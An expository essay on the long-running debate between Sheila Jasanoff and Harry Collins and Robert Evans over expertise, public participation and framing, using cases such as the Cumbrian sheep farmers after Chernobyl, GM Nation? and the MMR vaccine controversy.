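# Sheila Jasanoff's debate with Harry Collins and Robert Evans on expertise and who should decide

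## The 2002 proposal: expertise as a limit on participation

Sheila Jasanoff, Harry Collins and Robert Evans have disagreed since the early 2000s about who should take part in public decisions that depend on science or technology, and why. Jasanoff is a professor at the Harvard Kennedy School who studies the role of science in the law and politics of democracies. Collins is a sociologist at Cardiff University who helped establish the sociological study of science, much of it through work with physicists. Evans joined Cardiff in 1998, and he and Collins founded the approach to expertise that started the argument. They published their proposal in April 2002, and Jasanoff replied in 2003 that they had misdescribed both expertise and the reasons for public participation. None of them thinks experts should simply rule or the public should settle facts by voting.

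Jasanoff, Collins and Evans all work in science studies (STS), the social study of how people make scientific knowledge and technology, use them and give them authority. *What is STS?*, from Harvard's STS programme, traces the field to the years between the world wars and credits Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) with helping it take shape. By 2002 many people in the field wanted governments to listen to people besides certified experts, but they had said much less about how far this should extend.

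### Three waves and two problems

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002) discuss technical decision-making, by which they mean decisions where science or technology meets politics because the issue visibly matters to the public. Examples include whether people should eat British beef, whether a country should prefer nuclear power to coal, and whether a village should accept a quarry. They argue that a government risks paralysis if it refers such questions to the widest democratic process, but invites popular opposition if it just follows the best expert advice.

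Collins and Evans divide the history of their field into three waves. In the 1950s and 1960s, social analysts mostly tried to explain and reinforce the success of science. Scientific training gave people authority in their own field and often in others, and decisions were made from the top down. From the early 1970s, a second wave of sociologists studied how scientists end their disputes and found that experiments, observations and theories could not settle them without social factors. Science began to look like an ordinary human activity. Sociologists turned to how courts, inquiries and governments apply the label "expert", and Collins and Evans say that in doing so they lost the ability to tell experts from non-experts. The proposed third wave, "Studies of Expertise and Experience", would restore that distinction while keeping the second wave's findings. Both men had done second-wave work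 and meant to continue it.

Collins and Evans apologise in advance for caricaturing their colleagues, and say the project depends on the broad sweep of ideas rather than on historical accuracy. This is a significant concession, because their complaint that STS had dissolved the line between experts and the public rests on that caricature. One of the journal's referees rejected the complaint outright, saying that work showing how people negotiate the boundaries of expertise was never meant to imply that anyone should have a say in expert decisions. Collins and Evans replied that there is no way to rule anybody out without a criterion of expertise, and that many readers had concluded that anyone should have a say. Their reply assumes that only a criterion of expertise could limit participation. They name some writers who they thought went too far, including Hilary Arksey, who, as they read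 her, moved from what sufferers of repetitive strain injury know about their condition to a high opinion of the public's skills in general.

Collins and Evans distinguish two problems. The Problem of Legitimacy is the loss of political acceptance when certified experts alone decide. They think STS had solved it, at least intellectually, by showing that the basis of decisions can and should be wider. The Problem of Extension is how far participation should then extend, and they think the field had no answer to it. They want one because the public can be wrong. Their examples include a useless battery additive whose supporters lobbied until the head of the US National Bureau of Standards lost his job (he later got it back), and the fall in British measles vaccination over a supposed link with autism that almost no scientist accepted. Still, they admit that the practical politics of the day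 mostly concerned legitimacy, and that the pressing task was usually to curb experts who handed down judgements in secret. They call the Problem of Extension academic, but say it "might be tomorrow's" problem.

Timing gives the question of who counts as an expert some urgency. On the second-wave view, an observer can identify the real experts in a controversy only after it is clear whose claims won. Collins and Evans call this the "expert's regress". Historians can wait, but ministers usually have to decide before the scientists agree. Somebody therefore has to pick the experts while the dispute is still open, and Collins and Evans think sociologists should help because knowledge is their subject. Collins had already taken sides in this way in arguments about artificial intelligence. In a 2019 chapter that reuses the original paper's title, Collins and Evans describe the aim as the "best"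 decision rather than the "right" one, because learning which decision was right can take half a century or more, while a government can find the best experts now. The timing argument shows that someone must choose early, but whether anyone can choose well depends on having a workable account of expertise.

### Expertise as something real

Collins and Evans begin by treating expertise as real, something a person has or lacks regardless of what others call them. They start from a case their colleagues know at first hand, the sociologist who goes to study a laboratory. The sociologist arrives with no expertise, too little even to do the fieldwork. With effort, the sociologist may acquire interactional expertise, which is enough command of a field's language to discuss it well with specialists, without being able to do the work. Occasionally a sociologist reaches contributory expertise, which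 is enough skill and experience to add to the field. Collins had failed completely to gain interactional expertise in the physics of amorphous semiconductors, but learned enough about experiments on paranormal metal-bending to publish on them in *Nature*. Sociologists work hard to get from one level to the next and sometimes fail, which would be odd if expertise were only a label that others apply.

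Collins and Evans add other abilities. The manager of a large physics project may have "referred" expertise from having done research in a neighbouring field. A translator can move between two groups of specialists. "Discrimination" means using social knowledge to judge whom to believe, such as whether someone has a record of unreliable claims, contradicts themselves, or is making a suspiciously self-serving claim. Ordinary citizens have some of this ability. Most people who dismiss cold fusion know nothing of the physics, but they have learned that mainstream scientists tried it and gave up. Collins and Evans leave open how much weight each ability should get.

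Experience alone does not make someone an expert. Long practice at lying in bed, for example, does not count as expertise, because anyone can do it. Astrologers are harder to exclude, since drawing up a chart takes skill that outsiders lack. Collins and Evans exclude them because astrologers' skills are not continuous with those of the scientists working on the problem, but admit that they can say almost nothing more about how to choose the relevant fields. This leaves a gap in their proposal, because they also say that the relevant fields must be chosen before anyone can judge who is good within them.

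The step that lets outsiders in depends on the core-set, the small group of researchers directly engaged in settling a scientific controversy. It may have only a dozen members. They hold the same degrees as thousands of other scientists, but they have also done the relevant experiments or worked with the relevant theories. If experience is what qualifies a physicist for the core-set, the lack of a certificate cannot disqualify someone else whose experience is just as relevant. Collins and Evans call such a person an experience-based expert, someone with real specialist skill gained by experience and not recognised by a certificate. Even a sceptic might reasonably accept this step, because it uses the scientists' own way of ranking each other.

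(Correction to the last sentence above, which came out garbled: it should read only "The argument uses the scientists' own way of ranking each other.")

### Two halves of a decision

Collins and Evans draw the result as an oval cut in half by a horizontal line. The top half is technical and contains the core-set. Beside the core-set is a small rectangle representing experience-based experts, with a channel leading into the core. The bottom half is political, and everyone belongs there, as a citizen or as someone with a stake in the outcome. Scientists appear twice, in the technical half for their specialism and in the political half as members of the public.

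Scientists outside their own specialism therefore have the same standing as other citizens. On reactor safety, for example, a botanist has no more standing than a bus driver. Collins and Evans think the old habit of deferring to scientists in general did damage, because scientists outside the core-set get simplified accounts of a controversy from colleagues, journals and the news, and so tend to become certain sooner than the people doing the experiments. Collins calls this "distance lends enchantment".

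People also enter the political half by right and the technical half by merit. A survey, a vote or a solicitor can represent what stakeholders want, but experts have to exercise their skills themselves. Collins and Evans accept that politics influences the technical half. The historian Steven Shapin had shown, for example, that local politics influenced what anatomists in nineteenth-century Edinburgh saw in the brain. But they argue that discovering such an influence does not justify it, just as discovering bias in a court is no reason to want more of it.

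### The Cumbrian sheep farmers

Collins and Evans take their main case from the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. In early May 1986 thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto British uplands. *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026) describes what followed. The government assured people that there was no risk to health. On 13 May the agriculture ministry found Cumbrian lamb at 1,500 becquerels per kilogram, against a limit of 1,000. On 20 June it banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected parts of Cumbria and North Wales for three weeks, and on 24 July it made the ban indefinite. According to the Food Standards Agency's *Post-Chernobyl monitoring and controls survey reports*, restrictions eventually covered around 9,800 holdings and more than four million sheep across the UK. The last controls ended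 on 1 June 2012.

The three-week forecast was sensible on the assumption that the lambs would eat no more caesium. Lambs excrete caesium fast enough to halve its concentration about every 12 days, so an animal at 1,500 becquerels would fall to roughly 450 in that time. Government scientists expected the soil to bind the caesium and keep it out of new grass, as lowland clay does. But the fells are acid peat, where caesium stays mobile and goes back into the grass and then the sheep.

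The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers, and his *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) records what they knew that the scientists did not. Scientists spread bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, on test plots and kept sheep fenced in on them. The farmers warned that sheep used to open fell would lose condition behind fences and ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored the warning, and later quietly abandoned the trial for the reason the farmers had given. Officials also advised keeping lambs longer on the cleaner valley grass. The farmers knew this grass was so scarce that the flock would strip it within days, damaging the next year's breeding. One official mentioned straw as feed, but a farmer told Wynne he had never heard of a sheep that would even look at it.

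The farmers could judge whether a remedy or an experiment would work on a real hill farm. Collins and Evans count this as contributory expertise, complementary to the scientists' and in some respects greater. It did not include soil chemistry, and the farmers did not catch the mistake about peat. (Some ecologists told Wynne afterwards that they had known the contamination would last and had warned the government.) Collins and Evans also credit the farmers with long experience of sheep on mildly radioactive land, because the Windscale-Sellafield nuclear complex stood nearby. This claim is less convincing, since Wynne's examples concern sheep and grass, and the farmers had mainly learned from Sellafield whom to distrust.

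Collins and Evans therefore refuse to call the case "lay expertise". A layman is by definition not an expert, and the phrase suggests that anyone might be an expert, whereas the farmers were a small group with knowledge as specialised as any scientist's. Collins and Evans see two groups of experts, one without certificates, where others had seen experts and the public. Wynne's own explanation centred on trust and social identity. To separate the farmers' knowledge from their stake, Collins and Evans imagine London financiers buying the farms just before the accident and keeping the farmers on as managers. The financiers would acquire the owners' rights overnight, but the farmers would keep their knowledge and still belong in the core-set.

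Collins and Evans argue that it would have been enough for the scientists to learn to talk with the farmers about sheep, and that the farmers did not need to become scientists. Whichever side has this ability, which they call interactional expertise, is responsible for combining the two bodies of knowledge. If the scientists will not do this, someone fluent in both, perhaps a Greenpeace scientist or Wynne himself, should represent the farmers. AIDS activists in San Francisco represented themselves, entering the scientific discussion of treatments once they had learned its language.

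In other cases the theory supports less participation, which Collins and Evans count as one of its strengths. In July 1984 Britain's electricity board crashed a train into a flask for spent nuclear fuel in front of television cameras. The flask survived, and the board's chairman invited viewers to conclude that transporting the fuel was safe. Greenpeace's experts noticed that the organisers had removed the wheels of the flask's wagon and the rails beyond the point of impact, either of which could have made the crash worse if left in place. When Collins later showed the film to university audiences and asked them to criticise it, they always missed these features. This is decent evidence that viewers could not interpret the test, but weaker evidence about participation, since nobody had asked the viewers to decide anything.

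### How the type of science changes who takes part

The balance between the technical and political halves also depends on the science. Collins and Evans distinguish these types:

| Type | Example | Who should take part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public-use technology | Cars, personal computers | Users, as experts, because their use shapes the design |
| Local planning | A quarry or waste site | Residents, who know the local harms, with planners, who know the wider benefits |
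| Normal science | Settled results | Scientists, as consultants |
| Golem science | Whether "mad cow" disease causes the human brain disease CJD | The core-set on the facts; the public, with a large say, on what to do meanwhile |
| Historical science | Ecological effects of genetically modified crops | Specialists and public together, through lasting institutions |
| Reflexive historical science | Global warming | The same, plus experts in politics and policy, because human choices alter the outcome |

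"Golem science" is science that could become settled but has not yet. Historical science deals with unique, complicated trends on which Collins and Evans expect no agreement in the foreseeable future. For both kinds, they want the political process to take priority at first, with technical work running alongside it. Specialists cannot decide alone what to do about an unsettled issue, partly because they do not have the answer and partly because the questions they were given may not match the public's concerns. Collins and Evans give little space to the second reason, which is about framing. Framing is the choice of what question to ask, and therefore of which facts, risks and people count in answering it.

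### The preference underneath

Collins and Evans build their proposal from the case of esoteric science, such as the search for gravitational waves, where they take it as obvious that only the core-set should judge. Steven Yearley, a sociologist who refereed the paper, asked whether they would also say that only people with the right training and experience of galleries should judge Tracey Emin's unmade bed, then a notorious exhibit at the Tate Gallery. He suggested that restricting who judges makes sense only if one assumes that quality is really there to be found, and second-wave sociology had got much of its force from refusing to make that assumption about science.

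Collins and Evans grant that they need an assumption of this kind. They suggest that art may differ, since artists make it for an audience to experience. For science they offer no deeper proof, saying only that "this is the kind of society we like", one in which people with experience of an esoteric specialism judge what counts as true within it. They add that one sometimes has to make a judgement without a timeless justification for it. In a note, they write that the argument "stands and falls" on the reader's agreement to play by the rules of Western science.

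## The 2003 reply and the authors' answer

The June 2003 issue of *Social Studies of Science*, the journal that had published the proposal, carried three replies to it. Jasanoff (2003), in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies*, disputed the proposal's history of the field, account of expertise and reasons for involving the public. The other replies came from Wynne, whose study of sheep farmers had supplied the proposal's main case, and Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of science and technology policy. Collins and Evans (2003) answered all three in the same issue, in *King Canute meets the Beach Boys*. (In legend, Canute ordered the tide to stop.) Collins still recalled the "initial negative reaction" in a foreword to a 2019 book.

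Collins and Evans kept their division between technical and political questions, but the Cardiff position on framing soon became more detailed. In *Discriminating Citizens*, a working paper on public debate about genetics, Evans and his Cardiff colleague Alex Plows set out what experts and citizens should each do. They first presented the work in 2004, and Collins commented on drafts.

### A history without law and regulation

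Jasanoff objected that the story of three waves leaves out what STS had learned about law, regulation and politics. Some of this work was her own, including her 1990 book *The Fifth Branch*, which examined the scientific committees that advise American regulators. The political theorist Mark Brown counts it among studies of "boundary-work", which look at how people establish in practice what belongs to science and what belongs to politics. In *Politicizing science* (2015), he contrasts these studies with earlier attempts by philosophers and sociologists to define science once and for all.

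Collins and Evans discussed some of this research in an appendix on existing contributions to technical decision-making. But in their main account, they present it mostly as the reason sociologists could no longer tell who was an expert.

Collins and Evans's advance apology for caricature covers some of this, but not their use of the history to show that the field had no answer to the Problem of Extension. Courts and agencies deal with versions of that problem all the time. Since 1993, American federal judges have had to decide whether an expert's testimony is reliable enough for a jury to hear. Someone who had studied those courts would have had plenty to say about limits on participation, though more about the limits institutions do set than the ones they should set. Jasanoff's objection therefore weakens the claim that nobody had worked on the problem, but leaves open whether Collins and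 Evans had a good answer to it. Jasanoff (2012) described essays commemorating the field's classic books as a way of making a group identity, which is a fair description of the three waves too.

### Expertise in its setting

Jasanoff argued that expertise is more than a personal skill, because people acquire and use it within particular institutions and cultures. Someone who counts as an expert in one country's dispute may not count as one in another's.

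Collins and Evans already accepted part of this. They hold that a sociologist gains interactional expertise by spending time among specialists, so they too think expertise comes from belonging to a group. Evans and Plows go further, saying that every kind of expertise comes with values and takes up time that could have been spent learning something else. The rest of the objection is that institutions differ in whom they recognise. Collins and Evans have a good reply, which is that recognition and skill are different things. The Cumbrian farmers knew how sheep behave on open fell whether or not the agriculture ministry recognised it.

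The objection has more force against their treatment of relevance. A farmer's skill with sheep is a fact about the farmer, but whether it is relevant depends on what someone is trying to decide. The farmer has little to add if the ministry wants to know how fast caesium leaves a lamb's body, but the ministry can hardly do without the farmer if it wants to know how to keep lambs off the fell until they are clean enough to sell. So the choice of question affects who belongs among the experts, and officials in different countries may well choose different questions.

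In a note, Evans and Plows say the worry about relevance matters only if someone has to identify all the relevant experts in advance. They say the process should stay open to new kinds of expertise as people come to see their relevance. This is sensible advice, but it is hard to reconcile with the 2002 argument that ministers need help picking experts because they cannot wait. Someone also still has to decide which newcomers to let in.

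In *The Physicist and The Sheep Farmer*, the legal scholar Ari Waldman has recently compared the farmers' case with that of the *Lucky Dragon*, a boat exposed to fallout from an American thermonuclear test in the Pacific. Waldman concludes that expertise in political contexts is "never unmediated", which is close to Jasanoff's view.

### Why the public takes part

In the technical half of Collins and Evans's diagram, people qualify to take part by knowing something useful. Jasanoff thought this missed much of the purpose of participation. Citizens also take part to hold officials and experts to account and to question how they have framed an issue, since experts can otherwise give careful advice on the wrong question.

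American regulation is a good example. In a passage that Evans and Plows quote, Jasanoff points out that the law requires all federal agencies at least to give notice of proposed rules and seek comments. Anyone may comment on a proposed pollution limit, with or without relevant experience. The agency must respond to significant comments, and if it doesn't, a court can overturn the rule. This gives the public some power over the agency even when no commenter knows more chemistry than its staff.

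The example only partly refutes Collins and Evans. They never required expertise in the political half of a decision, where everyone has a right to take part, and they could place public comment there without changing the rest of their argument. But they had said too little about how the political half affects the questions experts are given, and most of what they had said concerned unsettled science. Experts can also be answering the wrong question when the science is settled. The 1984 train crash could help engineers establish whether a flask of spent nuclear fuel would survive an impact, but viewers needed no engineering knowledge to ask whether Britain should be producing and moving the fuel at all.

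Evans and Plows concede most of this. They write that expert debate is not the best place to decide whether a question is the right one to ask, and that political institutions can make that decision more legitimately. They also call the political side the much bigger problem. It includes the rules experts work under and choices about which research to fund or even prevent.

The remaining disagreement is about who should speak for the public. Evans and Plows favour citizen juries, in which a small representative group hears from experts with different views, discusses the evidence and reaches a judgement. They illustrate the choice with *GM Nation?*, a public debate about genetically modified crops held in Britain in 2003. Around 16,000 people attended some 670 public meetings, most of whom chose to come because they were already engaged. The organisers also recruited 77 people to match demographic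 criteria and put them into ten discussion groups. These recruits knew less about the crops than the people at the open meetings and were less hostile to them. They grew more sceptical and cautious as they learned more, but stayed less hostile. Evans and Plows think the 77 represented the public better than the 16,000 did, and even call the non-engagement of lay citizens "their chief virtue".

This seems right for finding out what a population would think after some reflection. It seems worse for finding out whether the question itself is wrong, because the people who notice that are often already involved. Evans and Plows interviewed activists who had campaigned against a genetics centre in Newcastle. The group taught itself genetics to take part in the argument, but one activist's main complaint was that medicine built around industry profits neglects diseases such as malaria and cholera.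 Evans and Plows value this kind of challenge. They want activists to raise it and other citizens to judge it, so that no interest group decides for everyone.

That division of labour is attractive, but it depends on the jury being free to change the question. In *GM Nation?* some critics found even the terms of reference too restrictive. Evans and Plows also acknowledge in a note that, under the relevant legislation, only scientific evidence could justify a ban on commercial growing. A representative jury that objected to the crops on economic or moral grounds would therefore have given the government no legal basis for a ban. Some genetics campaigners also doubted that activists should learn the science at all, since arguing in scientific terms might mean accepting that these were the right terms.

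### Who draws the line

Jasanoff also argued that the line between technical and political questions is itself a result of politics. When the government restricted sales of Cumbrian lamb, scientists could measure how much caesium a kilogram of meat contained. Setting the limit also required a judgement about how much risk people who eat lamb should bear, and how much cost to farmers was justified to reduce it. Because both the measurement and the limit are numbers, a government can treat both as technical and so take the judgement about risk away from the public, perhaps without anyone noticing.

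Collins and Evans already had a partial defence, because they refused to justify political influence on technical work. Brown describes this refusal as resistance to "extrinsic" politics. It rules out adjusting a caesium reading to please a minister, but it does not settle whether setting the caesium limit is a technical or a political matter.

Evans and Plows make the line more flexible. They describe technical and political "phases" of a decision, using the word as physicists do when they call ice, liquid water and steam phases of the same substance. A decision moves between phases according to how certain the knowledge is and how much is at stake politically. Neither phase has to come first, and the political phase includes making the rules for the technical one. Evans and Plows seem to agree with Jasanoff that political institutions help to place the line, but they still insist on keeping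 the two processes separate once it is there, because each has its own standards. They want experts to test claims about the world and citizens to make an informed choice about what to do.

Jasanoff's point does not refute that. People can know that a line is a human arrangement and still have good reasons to keep it, as courts do when they leave the law to the judge and the facts to the jury. Brown observes that something can have political origins or effects without anyone currently engaging in politics over it, just as something can be edible though nobody is eating it. By this standard, the limit on caesium was political from the start, but a technician checking a lamb against it was not thereby doing politics. If farmers had mounted a sustained challenge to the limit, or to where officials took their measurements, the testing would have become a site of politics as well.

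Brown criticises two overstatements. Calling all science essentially political makes it hard to say what changes when people politicise some part of it. Jasanoff's later description of the boundary as merely "perceived" is misleading, because she also rightly treats it as having real effects.

Jasanoff's last main point was that modern societies need both democracy and expertise, and that how to combine them depends on the context. Collins and Evans would not disagree, but they mean a different kind of context. In their table of sciences, the level of participation depends on the state of knowledge, so the ecological effects of genetically modified crops fall in the same row in Britain and the United States. Jasanoff looks to each country's law, institutions and political culture, which give the two countries reasons to handle the same crops differently. A government could consider both kinds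 of context.

### Wynne and Rip

Wynne (2003), in *Seasick on the Third Wave*, attacked what he called "propositionalism", roughly the habit of treating a public issue as a set of claims that are true or false. He thought Collins and Evans let science settle what an issue means and only then asked who was qualified to help resolve it. His later article, *Public Participation in Science and Technology*, argues that asking what qualifies the public to join in expert practices distracts from how public issues come to take the form they do. Many of the sheep farmers, for instance, suspected that some of the caesium came from Sellafield and predated Chernobyl, and Wynne traced their doubts about official assurances to their long relationship with the nuclear industry and the authorities. A ministry could have consulted them fully about grazing without addressing this suspicion. Collins and Evans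 can reply that the source of the caesium is a factual question, and that once the farmers had raised it, someone with the right skills had to investigate. Their answers did not persuade Wynne, and Wynne (2008) still listed both their 2002 and 2003 papers among discussions that shared "important misconceptions" of his work.

Rip (2003), in *Constructing Expertise*, criticised Collins and Evans for starting from the core-set. The core-set comes from studies of disputes such as the one over gravitational waves, where a few laboratories are trying to answer the same question and nobody doubts who is involved. Public issues seldom start that way. Deciding what to do about sheep on the fells took knowledge of soil, animals, farming, food markets and radiation doses, and no existing group of researchers had all of it. Someone had to assemble the experts, and in doing so partly decided what the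 problem was. Collins and Evans can widen an existing core-set to include farmers, but they offer much less guidance on assembling one. This is the same gap as the one over relevance, and Rip's criticism suggests that it comes from their choice of starting case.

### How far, or doing what?

Brown thinks the exchange, including the replies by Jasanoff and Wynne, concentrated on "how far" participation should extend into technical decisions and neglected what people do when they participate. He calls this a spatial way of thinking about politics, because it addresses where politics happens but not what it consists of. He prefers an account that starts from activities, meaning purposeful efforts to reach decisions that bind everyone, under conditions of power and conflict.

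This describes the 2002 diagram very well, with its two halves and its channel into the core-set, but it is less fair to Jasanoff. Commenting on a proposed rule, challenging how an agency has framed a risk and taking the agency to court are all activities, and she argued that they have purposes besides supplying knowledge. Evans and Plows also describe an activity in some detail when they explain how a citizen jury should work.

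Thinking about activities makes the remaining difference easier to see. Brown, building on work by Darrin Durant, separates two ideas of democracy in STS, one emphasising open-ended challenges to established institutions and the other making collective decisions through them. A citizen jury belongs mostly to the second. Jasanoff's position has elements of both, since public comment is an established procedure that people can use to challenge the institution running it.

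Brown argues that professional norms are generally a more reliable and amiable way of organising research than political negotiation, as long as the norms seem effective and legitimate to the people they affect. The search for gravitational waves easily meets that condition because its results change little for anyone outside physics. The official science of the Cumbrian fells no longer met it by the time farmers were asking about Sellafield.

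## How the two positions developed, 2003 to 2025

Jasanoff's reply to Collins and Evans was mostly about what they had left out. In *Technologies of Humility* (2003), she said more about what governments should do. Governments rely on predictive methods such as risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis. Jasanoff calls these "technologies of hubris" because they focus on what analysts already know and give a false impression of completeness. She would keep them but add "technologies of humility", habits of discussing what nobody can fully predict or control.

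### What to ask, and whom to trust

Jasanoff picks out four subjects for this discussion: framing, vulnerability, distribution and learning. Her example of bad framing is chemical testing, where regulators have refined their tests of single chemicals, but people are exposed to many at once and the tests don't measure their combined effects. On vulnerability, she objects that analysts sort people into biological groups, such as the most susceptible, and leave out history, place and social ties. Of two equally frail pensioners, for instance, the one without neighbours to check on them is in more danger from a flood.

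Distribution is about who gains and who loses. In 1998 a small American company patented a way to make crops produce sterile seed, which would stop farmers from saving seed for the next season. When rumours spread that Monsanto would buy the company, activists named the technique "Terminator" and campaigned until Monsanto backed down. Jasanoff suggests the campaigners were making an assessment that official bodies had failed to make. Her example for learning is the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands. The chemical industry improved its internal accounting and communication about risk, but developed no new way to assess the dangers of moving a technology between very different industrial cultures.

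Jasanoff wants the public involved in all four discussions, but she doesn't think participation is enough. In 1998 Senator Richard Shelby got Congress to require public access to data from publicly funded research. He wanted the data from a Harvard study that supported strict limits on fine particles in the air. Jasanoff describes this sort of openness as a way to challenge scientific points on political grounds. Collins and Evans could have used the same example. An official can use her four subjects to decide what to discuss, but they give little help in deciding whose answer to accept when the discussion ends in disagreement.

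Jasanoff took up that problem in *Judgment under Siege* (2005). Policymakers often ask experts questions that no single discipline can answer, so experts have to offer judgement as well as knowledge. She calls this the "three-body problem" of expert legitimacy, a pun on the problem in physics. The three bodies are the body of knowledge, the individual expert, and the committee or agency through which the expert gives advice. She argues that a government needs public trust in all three, and that each country she studied concentrates on one.

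The differences reflect what Jasanoff calls civic epistemology, which she defines in *Civic Epistemologies* as the culturally specific ways in which publics expect the state's knowledge and reasoning to be produced, tested and used. Americans look for sound science and professional standing, and accuse experts of political bias more often than people elsewhere do. The British rely on the individual adviser's discernment and record of public service. Germans trust committees whose members represent the relevant viewpoints, often under detailed legal rules.

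Each habit has a drawback. In Britain, a small group of trusted advisers could misjudge "mad cow" disease despite good intentions. In Germany, a committee that already represents everyone leaves little room for an individual citizen's objection. These are generalizations about whole countries, and one disaster isn't enough to show that a national style of advice caused it. They do help explain why the same evidence can satisfy people in one country but not in another. But public confidence in a claim is a poor guide to whether it is true, as the British experience shows.

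By 2017 the dispute had a new setting. Oxford Dictionaries had chosen "post-truth" as its word of 2016, the year of the Brexit referendum and Donald Trump's election. Jasanoff and Simmet (2017), in *No funeral bells*, objected that the word implies a past in which facts came first and politics followed. They argue that values enter public facts in four ways:

- Someone chooses which parts of people's experience matter enough to investigate.
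- The institutions that produce the facts follow public values about how to use expertise.
- Calling something a fact can close it to democratic argument.
- Societies use facts to imagine the future they want.

On climate change, Jasanoff and Simmet accept the science and call the Trump administration's attack on it blatant. But they also ask what hot days and shrinking sea ice mean for how poorer people in Michigan or Mississippi want to live, and who should work that out with them. They want governments to explain who made a factual claim, for what purpose, on what evidence, and how others could challenge it. Reality should be up for debate, they write, "if that debate is about whose reality counts and by what measures", an important condition that a hostile reader can easily leave out.

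### Sorting and testing expertise

Collins and Evans spent these years working out how to tell who knows what. Their 2007 book *Rethinking Expertise* expanded the original categories into a much longer classification. It starts with "ubiquitous" expertise, such as the ability to speak the language, which nearly everyone acquires while growing up. It then covers ways of learning about a science from outside, from remembering a fact printed on a beer mat to reading the research papers. Even someone who has read all the papers lacks interactional expertise, which takes long conversation with the specialists.

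This distinction mattered in South Africa, where then-president Thabo Mbeki refused to distribute antiretroviral drugs during the AIDS epidemic, claiming that research showed them to be unsafe and ineffective. Many babies were born with HIV infections that the drugs could have prevented. In *Virtual diversity*, Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2024) point out that the drugs were indeed debated on the internet, but that the scientists arguing against them could no longer publish in regular journals. A reader from outside the field could easily miss that the argument was over.

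The Cardiff group tests for interactional expertise with the Imitation Game, which resembles Alan Turing's test for machines. A judge who belongs to a group questions a real member and an outsider posing as one, and tries to tell them apart. Collins took a version after some thirty years of studying gravitational-wave physicists. A gravitational-wave physicist set seven questions, and Collins and another physicist in the field answered them. Nine more physicists compared the two sets of answers. Seven couldn't tell which set was the physicist's, and the other two picked Collins's, as *Nature* reported in 2006.

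That is good evidence that a person can learn to talk like a specialist without doing the work. But the test had only one candidate and seven questions, and the judges could not ask follow-up questions. Someone must also have chosen the group before the game can be played. The game could show whether an official has learned to talk about sheep like a hill farmer, but not whether the ministry should consult hill farmers, which is the question the 2002 proposal left open.

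### Science as a check on power

In *Why Democracies Need Science* (2017), Collins and Evans moved from asking who has expertise to asking why a democracy should value it. As Collins, Evans and Weinel summarise the argument in *STS as science or politics?* (2017), science shares many values with democracy, at least with forms that are neither populist nor very direct, so people should choose science even where they can't justify the choice by its practical benefits. Collins and Evans call this "elective modernism", and it develops the preference they had admitted to in 2002.

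Politically, this serves as a check on leaders who call whatever suits them true. The book proposes a committee of natural and social scientists, nicknamed "the Owls", to tell governments what the experts agree on and how firmly. A government could still reject the advice, but it would have to do so openly, without pretending that the experts supported it.

Collins and Evans know that scientists often fall short of these values. They respond by defining an institution by what its members aspire to, which in science means finding the truth about the observable world and reporting it honestly. On this view, a dishonest scientist does not discredit science, just as a corrupt judge does not discredit the courts. This is a reasonable defence of the ideal, but ministers take advice from actual scientists. To know whether those scientists live up to the ideal, ministers need the scrutiny of people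 and institutions that Jasanoff has been asking for.

### The quarrel over post-truth

Many people in STS try to explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of social causes, a principle called symmetry. The sociologist Steve Fuller suggested that post-truth politics was this principle applied to everything, and that the field should claim it. Sergio Sismondo disagreed in *Post-truth?* (2017), an editorial in *Social Studies of Science*. Studies of how scientists make knowledge show that it takes infrastructure, effort, ingenuity and ways of checking, so a Twitter account cannot replace a laboratory. People who say that knowledge could have turned out otherwise rarely mean that it could easily have done so. Sismondo thought that destroying existing ways of making knowledge would most likely lead to authoritarianism. He also called the field's debates about expertise "oddly irrelevant"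 when so many voters were rejecting experts altogether, and he named both Jasanoff's account and that of Collins and Evans.

Collins and colleagues replied that post-truth politics also takes hard work, as Joseph Goebbels's propaganda did, so effort can't be what separates it from science. They argue that by showing political work going on inside science, sociologists opened the ground to every kind of politics, including the radical right. They claim only a "resonance" between STS and post-truth politics, leaving aside whether STS caused anything. Neither side offers evidence that politicians or voters got their ideas from sociologists, and it would be surprising if many had.

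Collins and colleagues have a better argument than the resonance, which is not much of a charge. Sociologists are indignant when tobacco companies pay scientists to keep a false controversy going, and also when officials ignore farmworkers who know how people actually use a herbicide. In both cases, the sociologists assume that some people know more than others and that good science exists. If STS scholars rely on these standards, they ought to be able to defend them.

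The same exchange shows how little the two sides had moved on framing. Collins and colleagues quote Jasanoff's complaint, from a 2017 handbook chapter, that anyone who looks mainly at citizens' technical knowledge "misses the politics that frames the debate". They answer that they had dealt with framing repeatedly. They had acknowledged it, and Evans and Plows had gone further. But the Cardiff group put most of its effort into classifying and testing expertise, so Jasanoff's complaint is fair as a description of emphasis.

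### The MMR vaccine

The combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) is the hardest case for both positions. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield, a gastroenterologist in London, and his colleagues published a paper in *The Lancet* that described twelve children and suggested that the vaccine was linked to bowel disease and autism. Sorell (2007) recounts that the publicity reduced uptake of the vaccine in Britain and led more parents to ask for separate vaccinations.

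The evidence against a link between MMR and autism was good from the start and soon became very good. Epidemiologists detected no increase in autism in countries that had adopted MMR. In 2002 Kreesten Madsen and colleagues reported on more than 537,000 Danish children, about 82% of them vaccinated, and found that autism was no more common among those who had received MMR. *The Lancet* retracted Wakefield's paper in 2010. By then it had emerged that he had a financial interest in the claim and had recruited the children in his study unethically.

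The parents who organised against the vaccine were mostly asking a narrower question. They believed that MMR had triggered an illness combining autism and bowel problems in their own children, and they wanted doctors to investigate those children. The question was fair, because a population study can rule out a large effect but not harm to a very small number of unusually susceptible children. But the parents' experience couldn't answer it. British children had their first dose at around the age of one, not long before many parents first notice signs of autism, so some parents would have seen those signs soon after the dose even if the vaccine didn't cause them.

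Collins and Evans recommend following the epidemiology and continuing to use MMR. They treat the parents as having a stake in the decision but no specialist knowledge of the cause, unlike the Cumbrian farmers, who knew a great deal about sheep. Collins and colleagues call recommending vaccination "a kind of imperialism", since an elite is telling ordinary people how to live, but they accept it for the sake of children's health.

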